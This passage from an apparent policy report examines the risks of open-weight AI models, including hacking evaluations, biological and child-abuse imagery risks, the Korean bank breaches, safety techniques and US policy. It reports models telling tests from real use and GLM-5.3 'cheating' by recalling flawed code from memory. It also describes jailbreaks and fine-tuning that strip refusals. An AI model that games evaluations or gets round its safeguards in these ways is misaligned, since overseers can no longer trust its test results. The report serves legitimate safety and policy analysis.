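The second part tested whether a model could carry out a long attack alone. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with a foothold inside and must complete 32 steps in order, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, leaving it level with Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading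 model for hacking even when new.

UK AISI concluded that open models trailed closed models by four to seven months. Its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

The open models also cost less. On short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. One run of the network attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but UK AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its real costs may have differed.

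The institute stated several limits:

- The simulated network had no human defenders or defensive software, and a model lost nothing by setting off alarms.
- The network results rest on only a few simulations, so UK AISI treats them as weaker evidence than the short tasks.
- When a model stalled, the testers couldn't tell whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan.
- UK AISI didn't tune its set-up for the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.
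- The results cover hacking only, and they don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

Later tests of GLM-5.3 bore on that last question within weeks.

### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), finished on 8 July, CAISI judged that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. It placed GLM-5.2's hacking ability near that of Opus 4.6, which agrees with UK AISI's results on short tasks. GLM-5.2 was far behind the best closed models in hacking and programming but almost level with them on public science questions.

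| Test (scores in %) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building exploits for Chrome flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive: hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

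The ExploitBench score counts partial progress, so 21.4% doesn't mean GLM-5.2 fully exploited a fifth of the flaws. GLM-5.2 scored 24% in the joint report on Kimi K3, which doesn't change the ranking.

CAISI then tested GLM-5.2's safeguards by sending it 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when testers added publicly known jailbreaks (wording meant to get past refusals). In September 2025, CAISI found that an earlier Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests in a comparable test using a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models.

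A model can easily refuse a request that states a malicious purpose, but a real attacker has no reason to state one. When CAISI asked GLM-5.2 to build working exploits in ten ExploitBench tasks, without any malicious framing, the model never refused. The same request could come from a security team checking its own software, so it is hard for any developer to train a model to refuse only attackers.

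GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones, and in more detail. CAISI measured whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so the result is weak evidence of how much the model would help a would-be attacker.

All these safeguard tests used only prompts, so they measure how easily someone can misuse the published model by typing requests. CAISI calls the results a lower bound for that reason. It did not test copies altered to stop refusing. Refusals may stop a casual user, but a high refusal rate provides almost no information about what a determined user could get from the same download.

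### Later tests of Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and their successors

Newspapers presented the joint assessment of Kimi K3 as good news for American developers. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models. On the 32-step network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

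K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten runs, which the averages don't show. The best closed models finished in six or seven of ten, but an attacker who can easily retry may need only one success. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

GLM-5.3 brought a larger change. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 29 September 2026) compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April. GLM-5.3 built 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference small enough to be chance. On a separate internal test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4 of 100 tasks, according to Kumari. Neither GLM-5.2 nor Opus 4.6 had succeeded at any of them.

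Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Kumari reports that when Anthropic directly altered a copy of GLM-5.3, the model's refusals weakened and it could still do most of its normal work.

The House Committee on Homeland Security relies on a report that matches this one, but doesn't name the developer it came from. The committee's chairmen write that GLM-5.3 builds complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, and that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards takes a few thousand dollars of computing. The ExploitBench figures support the comparison for one kind of task, but they don't show that the two models are equal at hacking in general. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so independent results carry more weight.

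Those results suggest the same conclusion, but less dramatically. In September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated that it trailed the leading American systems by about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

The security firm Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to carry out 13 simulated attacks based partly on real incidents. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, Irregular's strongest result for an open model. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten attacks in a similar but not identical test.

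Irregular also found that memory may inflate some high scores. When GLM-5.3 looked for flaws that testers had planted in open-source code, it often reconstructed the original code from memory, which can reveal the flaw. This contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, and closed models do it too. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Claude Fable 5, but that benchmark uses known vulnerabilities, so memory may have helped there as well.

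A November test avoided this problem by having models attack newly built web applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the Israeli firm A Security compared two open models with five closed ones from Google, xAI and OpenAI. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, and GLM-5.3 was the only model to find every flaw at least once in three runs. DeepSeek cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, compared with $9.54 to $31.85 for the closed models. However, the firm gave the models their leads, left several costs out of the totals and didn't test any Anthropic models.

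The testing company Vals ran its tests on simulated corporate networks, which is closer to a full attack. DeepSeek completed 73% of the tasks on average, and OpenAI's Daybreak, which only trusted partners can use, completed 81%, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol.

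Estimates of the lag still differ.

| Open model | What testers compared | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Several hacking tests combined | About 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking ability | About 4 months | The Straits Times, citing the US government |
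| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's index of hacking ability | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

The last row comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The House chairmen wrote that nobody can still assume a safe six-month lead in areas such as cybersecurity. CAISI's figure supports them, but Epoch AI's doesn't. Epoch AI's figure is also longer than its estimate of how far open models trail overall, which is roughly four months.

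Testers usually switch off some of a closed model's safeguards to measure its full ability. Most criminals can't, so an open model's measured lag behind closed models can overstate how much less useful it is to them. A four-month-old open model that never refuses may be more useful to criminals than today's best closed model. The size of that advantage depends on how well the closed model's safeguards hold.

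### Biological weapons

A small increase in risk matters more in biology than in hacking, because a single biological attack could kill a great many people. The evidence on biological risk is also thinner. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help a novice develop a biological weapon. Anyone who downloads an open model of similar ability can run it without most of these safeguards.

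Open models have nearly caught up with closed ones in general biology. In Moonshot's November comparison, as reported by IT之家, three open models scored between 79.6 and 80.6 on the biology benchmark BioMysteryBench, while three leading closed models scored between 78.9 and 81.9. The benchmark doesn't test weapons work, but developers of open models can no longer assume that their models are much weaker at biology than closed rivals.

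OpenAI made one of the few direct measurements of marginal risk before it released gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how the company trained copies of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking, then compared them with other models. In biology, the altered copies did at most slightly better than existing open models and worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had placed below its threshold for high biological risk.

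This study examined how capable a misuser could make the model, which tests with prompts alone can't show. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and the models it used for comparison are now more than a year old. Tests of this kind also cover only what can be done on a computer. A person who receives correct instructions still needs materials, equipment and laboratory practice, and a benchmark can't show how often lacking these would stop an attack.

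### Sexual images of children

There is evidence of large-scale harm from AI-generated sexual images of children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such images and has them taken down, studied one dark-web forum in *How AI Is Being Abused to Create Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* (2023). Users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images there in a month. Analysts examined 11,108 of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal. The charity warned that offenders could legally download everything they needed and then generate images offline, undetected.

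Applying the four steps shows fairly clearly that open image models add harm here that neither the alternatives nor the defences offset. The threat is an offender who wants realistic sexual abuse images of children, sometimes of a real child. Before open image models existed, making them took skilled editing or the abuse of a child. Closed services can block such requests and report the customer. Platforms and police find much of this material by matching it against databases of known images, which doesn't work on new images.

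The foundation counted 13 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. Those counts don't show which models produced the videos, and closed services contribute to the problem too. In January 2026, the foundation found sexual images of girls that appeared to come from xAI's closed Grok service. xAI then restricted the feature, but a developer can't restrict copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

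Many of these image generators run on an ordinary home computer, and most are years old. A law that applied only to the most capable new models would not cover them.

### What the South Korean bank breaches show

The most serious recorded attack involving open-weight models began in late September 2026. Within days, seven South Korean financial firms reported leaks affecting more than 67,000 people, according to *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (The Korea Times, 2026). The leaked data included names, resident registration numbers, incomes and loan limits. *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that demand deposits at the five largest banks fell from 675.5 trillion won to 655.4 trillion in 11 days, a drop of about $15 billion. Deposits also move for other reasons, however.

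The attacker had left some of their own files open to the internet, so investigators could see the attacker's tools. The security firm CrowdStrike found ARTEX, an open-source Chinese program that sends AI agents to look for weak points in a network. The Korea Times' *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026) reports that ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and the closed Grok 4.6 in Anthropic's coding program, Claude Code.

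The House chairmen call the breaches an early warning. The breaches do show that criminals use open-weight models in real attacks, and AI probably made this campaign faster. Lim Jong-in, a professor of information security at Korea University, said human hackers would have needed weeks or months to plan and carry out attacks on this scale, according to The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026).

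It is much less clear that the attack depended on published weights. The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks* reports that the attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a proxy or reseller instead of running a private copy. If the intermediary was passing requests to DeepSeek's own service, a closed DeepSeek model could have worked just as well, but if the intermediary was hosting the public weights, their release did matter. ARTEX can also connect to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose safeguards might or might not have stopped the attacker.

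The methods weren't especially advanced either. The attacker looked for poorly protected systems that loan agents, contractors and employees used, and probably tried passwords stolen in earlier breaches. None of this clearly required a model as good at building exploits as GLM-5.3.

Police have not identified the attacker. The Straits Times' *AI-powered attacks on South Korean financial sectors linked to Chinese DDoS group* reported that the Korean firm Logpresso found a possible link to a Chinese group that is paid to flood websites with traffic, but Logpresso said this did not prove who carried out the breaches. ARTEX's developer stopped updating the tool and ended public distribution because of the misuse, but people who already had a copy could keep using it.

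Other records provide weaker evidence. In June, users of Russian-language forums discussed how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). These discussions show interest in misusing the model, but not that it caused damage. In August, the firm Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An open-source agent can run on a closed model, so that finding alone doesn't show that the attacker used an open-weight model.

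The public record probably misses some misuse, because no provider keeps logs of what people do with private copies. Investigators know which models the Korean attacker used only because the attacker was careless.

### Defenders use the same models

The models that help attackers also help the people who protect software. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, including over 1,000 serious ones, some in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. It also offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Those are the company's own figures, and finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the July break-in is better documented.

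Low prices should also help defenders, since a small company can afford to test its systems often at a few dollars a test. But A Security found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash strayed from its assigned lead more often than the other models, in at least 4.5% of cases. An attacker wouldn't mind, but a security team's tool might touch a system the team has no permission to test.

People disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Both could be right, since a large software company with its own security staff may gain more than its attackers,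 while a hospital running old equipment probably falls further behind them.

### The lag gives defenders time to prepare

UK AISI argues that the lag matters because it gives defenders time. If the best closed model can find a new kind of flaw today, organisations with access to it have a few months to fix their systems before anyone can download a model that does the same.

GLM-5.3 is a test of this idea. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. The defenders had about four months before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which had similar results on ExploitBench, in August. Z.ai's staged release of the weights added two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require organisations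 to register before using their most capable hacking models.

Whether four months is enough depends on how quickly organisations install fixes, and many are slow. Early access to a closed model goes mostly to large software makers and security firms. A regional bank benefits only when its suppliers issue a fix and its staff install it. Attackers can find some weaknesses without an advanced model, including the reused passwords and neglected side systems in the Korean case. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to put basic protections in place and use AI in their defences.

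After the breaches, NH NongHyup, one of the five largest South Korean banks, said that in the second half of 2027 it would introduce an AI system to look for the bank's own weaknesses. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, by then anyone will probably be able to download a model that hacks as well as the best closed models of December 2026.

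## Can a model be made safer before its weights are released?

Developers can make a model somewhat safer, but no method yet holds up against a skilled group with money and time. The best evidence is for leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In a 2025 experiment on biology, this safeguard withstood far more retraining than earlier methods had. It is less promising for preventing hacking, which depends heavily on ordinary programming skill. Testing and staged release help a developer decide whether and when to publish the weights, but don't change what people can do with them afterwards.

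### Why refusals give weak protection

Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests after it has learned most of what it knows. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so anyone who has the weights can train it to stop refusing.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI further trained a copy of the company's open model, gpt-oss, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. The copy's refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it could still answer graduate-level science questions about as well as before.

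Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals. A hospital that adapts a model to its own records might therefore remove some safeguards by accident.

Most people lack the expensive hardware and expertise needed to retrain the largest models. But one capable team can remove a model's refusals and post the altered copy for everyone else to use.

### Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

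Developers can search the training data for dangerous material and remove it before training starts, so that the model never learns it and can't output it. This is called data filtering.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the main experiment. A team from the research group EleutherAI, UK AISI and Oxford trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on all the data and the others on filtered versions.

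The filter had two stages. A program first searched for terms typical of risky biology and passed the roughly 92% of documents that contained too few to be flagged. A small language model then judged the rest, using less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model. The strictest version of the filter skipped this second check and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total.

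The researchers tested the models on questions about biology that is related to weapons work but harmless in itself. The filtered models did no better than guessing when they couldn't compare the possible answers side by side. The team found no loss of ability outside biology, but warned that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, in about 10,000 steps (a step is one small adjustment of the weights). The models resisted throughout, while earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

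Still, this retraining took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not a lot, but argue that good training data would be harder to get than computing power. The harmless dataset they used cost more than $200,000 to make, including its tests, and a dangerous one would require rarer expertise. These obstacles might stop an individual but probably not a government laboratory.

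Filtering also fails when someone gives the model the information that was removed. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and, for each one, gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer. The filtered models did well. The researchers point out that a person who can already find the right paper gains less from the model. That point is less reassuring for current models, which can search for papers themselves and combine what they find.

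The experiment used small models that were weak even for their size, so it doesn't show how well filtering works on a leading model. The evidence from OpenAI's gpt-oss is less encouraging. OpenAI filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved the weight of several biology datasets, but Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss had similar biology scores to o4-mini, a closed model trained without that halving. This suggests that light filtering achieves little. It doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving the weight of data on a subject is very different from removing it, and the two OpenAI models also differed in other ways.

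### Can filtering work for hacking?

In October 2026, Moonshot tried filtering hacking material out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company found that this material had got into two later stages of training, through the mid-training texts and the reinforcement-learning environments, where a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. Moonshot removed the material from both and kept the general programming tasks.

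Moonshot measured the effect by comparing the released model with a similar version trained without these measures. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model scored 81.0% and the other version 90.5%, according to The Indian Express article *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

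Filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. An attacker who can retry after a failure would lose less than the scores suggest.

Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a weak limit because it allows an open model to nearly match the best closed ones. By Moonshot's own figures, K3.1 Pro scored about 20 points higher than GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, so its release probably raised the level of hacking ability available to anyone who can download a model.

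The filtering may have come too late to do more. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, Moonshot could withhold further practice at hacking but couldn't remove what the base model had already learned. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered their data from the start.

A more basic difficulty is that hacking draws on knowledge far more common than most of the biology O'Brien and colleagues removed. They suspect that filtering works on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, which describes much of that biology. But a programmer has to understand how software uses memory to write a fast program, and an attacker needs the same understanding to exploit a memory flaw. A filter strict enough to remove it would ruin the model for programming.

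A model's hacking ability also depends on its general skill at long tasks. Wallace and colleagues found that most of the causes of gpt-oss's failures at hacking tasks had little to do with security. The model wasted time on slow commands, used its tools badly and gave up on promising approaches too soon. Developers are working to fix these weaknesses for ordinary customers, so hacking ability will probably keep rising even if they remove every document about hacking from the training data.

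Specialised practice makes a difference, though, as the jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 showed. A developer can avoid some of that increase by leaving such practice out, but someone else with enough computing power could add it later. Hacking exercises are also easier to find than dangerous biology data. Wallace and colleagues built a training set of 264 exercises from competition puzzles, whose answers a computer can check. The training barely helped gpt-oss, but that model lacked the general skills that K3.1 Pro has.

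Filtering for hacking therefore looks like it could slow the spread of some abilities, perhaps by months, and is worth doing if it costs little. A useful next test would be to retrain K3.1 Pro on hacking tasks and measure how much work it takes to get back to 90.5%.

Making a model worse at exploiting flaws probably also makes it worse at helping defenders confirm that a flaw is real or reconstruct an attack, as Hugging Face needed to do in July. Moonshot could offer an unfiltered version to vetted security teams through its own service, but those teams would lose the privacy of running the model themselves.

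### Training that resists later change

Some researchers try to make safeguards harder to remove by changing the finished model. The best-tested method, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal calculations when the subject is dangerous and leave them unchanged otherwise. A variant disturbs those calculations during training to provoke the unwanted behaviour, then trains the model against it.

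O'Brien and colleagues tested both versions alongside filtering. Circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering when people could only type prompts, and it had a similarly small effect on general ability. It was better than filtering at stopping a model from using dangerous information in text the user supplied. But it quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles, while the same fine-tuning did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of risky biology.

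The likely reason is that circuit breaking suppresses knowledge the model still has. Tse and colleagues describe the same problem with "unlearning", which tries to delete knowledge from a trained model. Researchers have undone leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning the model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

Stronger methods can damage the model. O'Brien and colleagues left out one called TAR because it was delicate and required a lot of computation. In earlier studies, TAR had limited success resisting fine-tuning, made the model's writing less fluent and weakened unrelated abilities.

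Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave the best overall protection, but every combination failed when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the relevant text.

Tse and colleagues describe newer work that trains selected abilities into separate modules, which a developer could withhold when it publishes the rest of the model. Researchers have shown this only at small scale. Another newer proposal is to encrypt the weights so that the model runs only with authorisation. Nobody has demonstrated this on a frontier model, and a model that needs permission to run would lose much of what people value in open weights.

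### Testing the worst version before publishing

A developer can also make the most dangerous version of its model it can, and test that version before deciding whether to publish the original.

OpenAI says in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach the company's "High" level of danger in biology, chemistry or hacking. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

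Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. For biology, they trained gpt-oss to search the web and gave it specialist data, including laboratory instructions with deliberate errors that it had to find. For hacking, they trained it on the competition puzzles.

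The altered model improved substantially in biology, partly because it had stopped refusing to answer questions. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed o3 model on one of OpenAI's tests and lower on the others. On tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1-0528. It still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory instructions.

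Hacking scores barely changed. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three quarters of them. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the altered model stayed below "High" in every area, and the company published the weights.

This is a much better test than counting refusals, and it costs nothing in useful ability because the developer never releases the dangerous version. It has other weaknesses:

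- The result is only as good as the attempt. Wallace and colleagues used small datasets and simple tools, and they didn't try putting back the material that OpenAI had filtered out.
- They compared an altered gpt-oss with unaltered rivals, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to other open models than it was.
- Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test can miss a dangerous ability.

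The test also goes out of date as tools and training methods improve, while the weights stay public. The OpenAI study by Wallace and colleagues describes what an attacker could do with gpt-oss in August 2025. They expected that even small open models might eventually reach the "High" level.

Later evidence suggests that testing models with their safeguards weakened or removed matters more now. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that the difference between a model with safeguards and the same model without them grows with size. Anthropic ran a test of this kind on an altered copy of GLM-5.3, which kept most of its abilities as its refusals weakened. But Z.ai had already published the weights, so the result could not affect the decision to release them.

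### Releasing in stages

A developer can also wait to publish a finished model's weights, as Z.ai did when it let security partners and then customers use GLM-5.3 first. While it waits, the developer can look for misuse and still withdraw the model.

Nobody has run a controlled experiment on this, so the evidence comes from releases. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to customers on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, UK AISI and CAISI made a preliminary assessment of its hacking ability. K3.1 Pro followed a similar schedule, with about 12 days between its announcement and the release of its weights.

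These periods are long enough for quick tests but too short for a thorough study or for most organisations to repair their systems. Announcing the publication date in advance also makes it harder to postpone or cancel the release. If a developer would publish the weights regardless of what the testers found, staging the release only delays the risk.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) examines when holding back weights helps. It argues that anyone who claims a delay gives others time to prepare should name the people affected, list what else those people could use, estimate how much the model would add to their abilities, and state which protections others can put in place and when.

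The answers to these questions are mixed for GLM-5.3. The two-week wait for its weights kept criminal gangs from running private copies during that time. But for part of the wait, they could have tried Z.ai's own service, where the company could watch for abuse. Two weeks could protect many Chrome users from a newly disclosed flaw, but a hospital that installs updates every three months would gain almost nothing.

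Delaying a release also makes legitimate users wait, including researchers who need the weights and small security teams that can't send sensitive data to an outside service. The developer may lose customers to a rival that publishes first. Giving the weights only to approved researchers would reduce some of these problems, but a single leak would make the model permanently public.

### Publishing a smaller or older model

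The simplest precaution is to keep the best model closed and release a weaker one. OpenAI's gpt-oss was less capable than o3 on most of the tests above, and the company found that other open models already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most biology tests. An older model adds little risk if criminals can already download one as good and defenders have had time to fix the flaws it can find.

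The drawback is losing some of the benefits that require a model near the frontier, such as price pressure on closed developers and help defending against sophisticated attackers. Businesses that want the best open model may choose a Chinese one instead.

Size is also becoming a poor guide to danger. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B nearly matches the far larger GLM-5.2 on a general index, and it would be much cheaper to retrain and easier to hide. A developer should therefore base the decision on what the model can do after retraining, whatever its size or age.

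### The November 2026 framework

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Tse and colleagues, combines most of these methods into one process. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote it with Z.ai. The framework is voluntary and covers only open models whose dangerous abilities are close to those of the leading closed models.

Under the framework, developers should identify risks, set limits, analyse the model, judge the result, reduce the risk and assign responsibility for these steps. They should consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after retraining and how well society can cope. Because nobody can recall released weights, the framework recommends stricter limits for an open model than for a closed one with the same abilities.

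The developer then places the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Condition | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards | Publishes the weights with documentation and follows up on problems |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with further measures | Releases in stages, limits access or offers only a hosted service while it evaluates publishing the weights |
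| Red | The model crosses a limit for unacceptable harm | Suspends or postpones release |

The green zone's condition is good because it assumes safeguards will fail. But the framework leaves the boundaries to overall judgement, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. It also presents Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 as a practical example of staged release, although Z.ai helped write the framework. GLM-5.3 is hard to fit into the green zone because altered copies kept most of its abilities. The staged release gave others time to prepare but didn't make the published weights safer.

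A small developer could afford many of the steps. The framework doesn't list prices, but the two 2025 studies give a rough idea of some of the costs.

| Step | Could a small developer afford it? |
|---|---|
| Documenting the model, its tests and its known risks | Yes, mostly staff time |
| Comparing it with existing open models on public tests | Yes, for a small model |
| Filtering the training data | Yes, if it trains from scratch; no, if it starts from another company's model |
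| Checking whether safeguards survive simple retraining | Usually; O'Brien and colleagues' retraining runs took 17 hours on two chips |
| Publishing a separate program that screens requests and answers | Yes, if it reuses an existing one, though users can switch it off |
| Limiting downloads to approved users at first | Probably, though checking applicants takes time |
| Worst-case testing like OpenAI's | No; the assumed computing budget alone was at least $1 million |
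| An outside audit with full access to the weights | Only with a funder or a public testing body |
| Following altered copies after release | In part; it can search public sites but can't see private copies |

For models well below the frontier, the framework recommends simplified evaluation and self-governance by the open-model community. That would suit a university that trains a small model for a minority language.

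Testing is harder for a small company that fine-tunes a frontier model. It may have few staff and little money, yet its model can be nearly as capable as the original, as Anysphere showed with Composer 2. If the company published the weights, the original developer's tests might no longer apply, since the framework calls for new tests after any material change in training. The company could repeat the cheaper checks itself, but it would probably need help from the original developer or a public institute for worst-case testing.

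## How has the federal government treated open models since 2023?

Neither the Biden nor the Trump administration has restricted the publication of model weights. The Biden administration studied whether to restrict it and found too little evidence to justify limits. The Trump administration endorsed open models in 2025 and, in August 2026, left them out of its voluntary programme for testing advanced models before release. The exemption made little difference at the time because American open models were well behind the best closed ones, but it will matter more as open models improve.

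### Biden's order and the NTIA report

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed the executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). An executive order instructs federal agencies, and a later president can cancel it. This one put off any decision on open weights. Section 4.6 asked the Commerce Department to study powerful models with widely available weights, according to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the department's office that carried out the study.

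The order contained little else about open models. According to Interconnects, it included them among the models that needed testing before release if training used more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic). The amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

NTIA published its findings in July 2024 in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It found too little evidence on marginal risk either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It added that a ban would make this evidence harder to gather, because researchers and regulators learn about open models by using them. Alan Davidson, who ran NTIA, said there had been "a strong narrative about risk" a year earlier, and he thought the report gave a more balanced view (O'Brien, 2024, *White House says there's no need to restrict 'open source' AI*).

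In place of restrictions, NTIA proposed a monitoring system with three steps:

1. Collect evidence on what open and closed models can do. For each risk, choose an indicator, a threshold and a set of possible responses.
2. Evaluate the evidence against those thresholds.
3. Act when a model crosses one, if the added risk substantially outweighs the added benefit.

NTIA wanted the government to monitor closed models because their abilities show what open models will probably be able to do later. It called the time between a closed model gaining an ability and open models matching it the "policymaking runway." Restrictions work best during that time, since nobody can remove an ability from circulation once an open model has it.

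The report also recommended that the government decide which models should be tested before their developers publish the weights, and release the results where possible. NTIA warned against choosing these models by size or computing power alone. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B was too small to meet the 2023 order's definition of a powerful model, yet on several tests it beat the much larger Llama 2 70B, which met the definition.

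If a threshold was crossed, possible responses included licensing models before release or allowing the public to use them only through a hosted service. NTIA said such limits would burden developers heavily and need significant evidence. Their success would also depend on other countries adopting similar limits.

NTIA's finding, which opponents of restrictions can cite, reflects the evidence available in mid-2024. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 two years later, and the South Korean bank breaches came after that. The monitoring plan remains more useful. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 trailed American models by about four months in hacking, which gives the government little time to write a rule after a new capability appears in American models.

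### An export rule that spared published weights

On 13 January 2025, in the Biden administration's last week, the Commerce Department published a rule controlling exports of advanced chips and some model weights. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that companies would need a licence to export the weights of a model trained with 10^26 operations or more. Officials would normally approve exports to a list of favoured countries and refuse them elsewhere.

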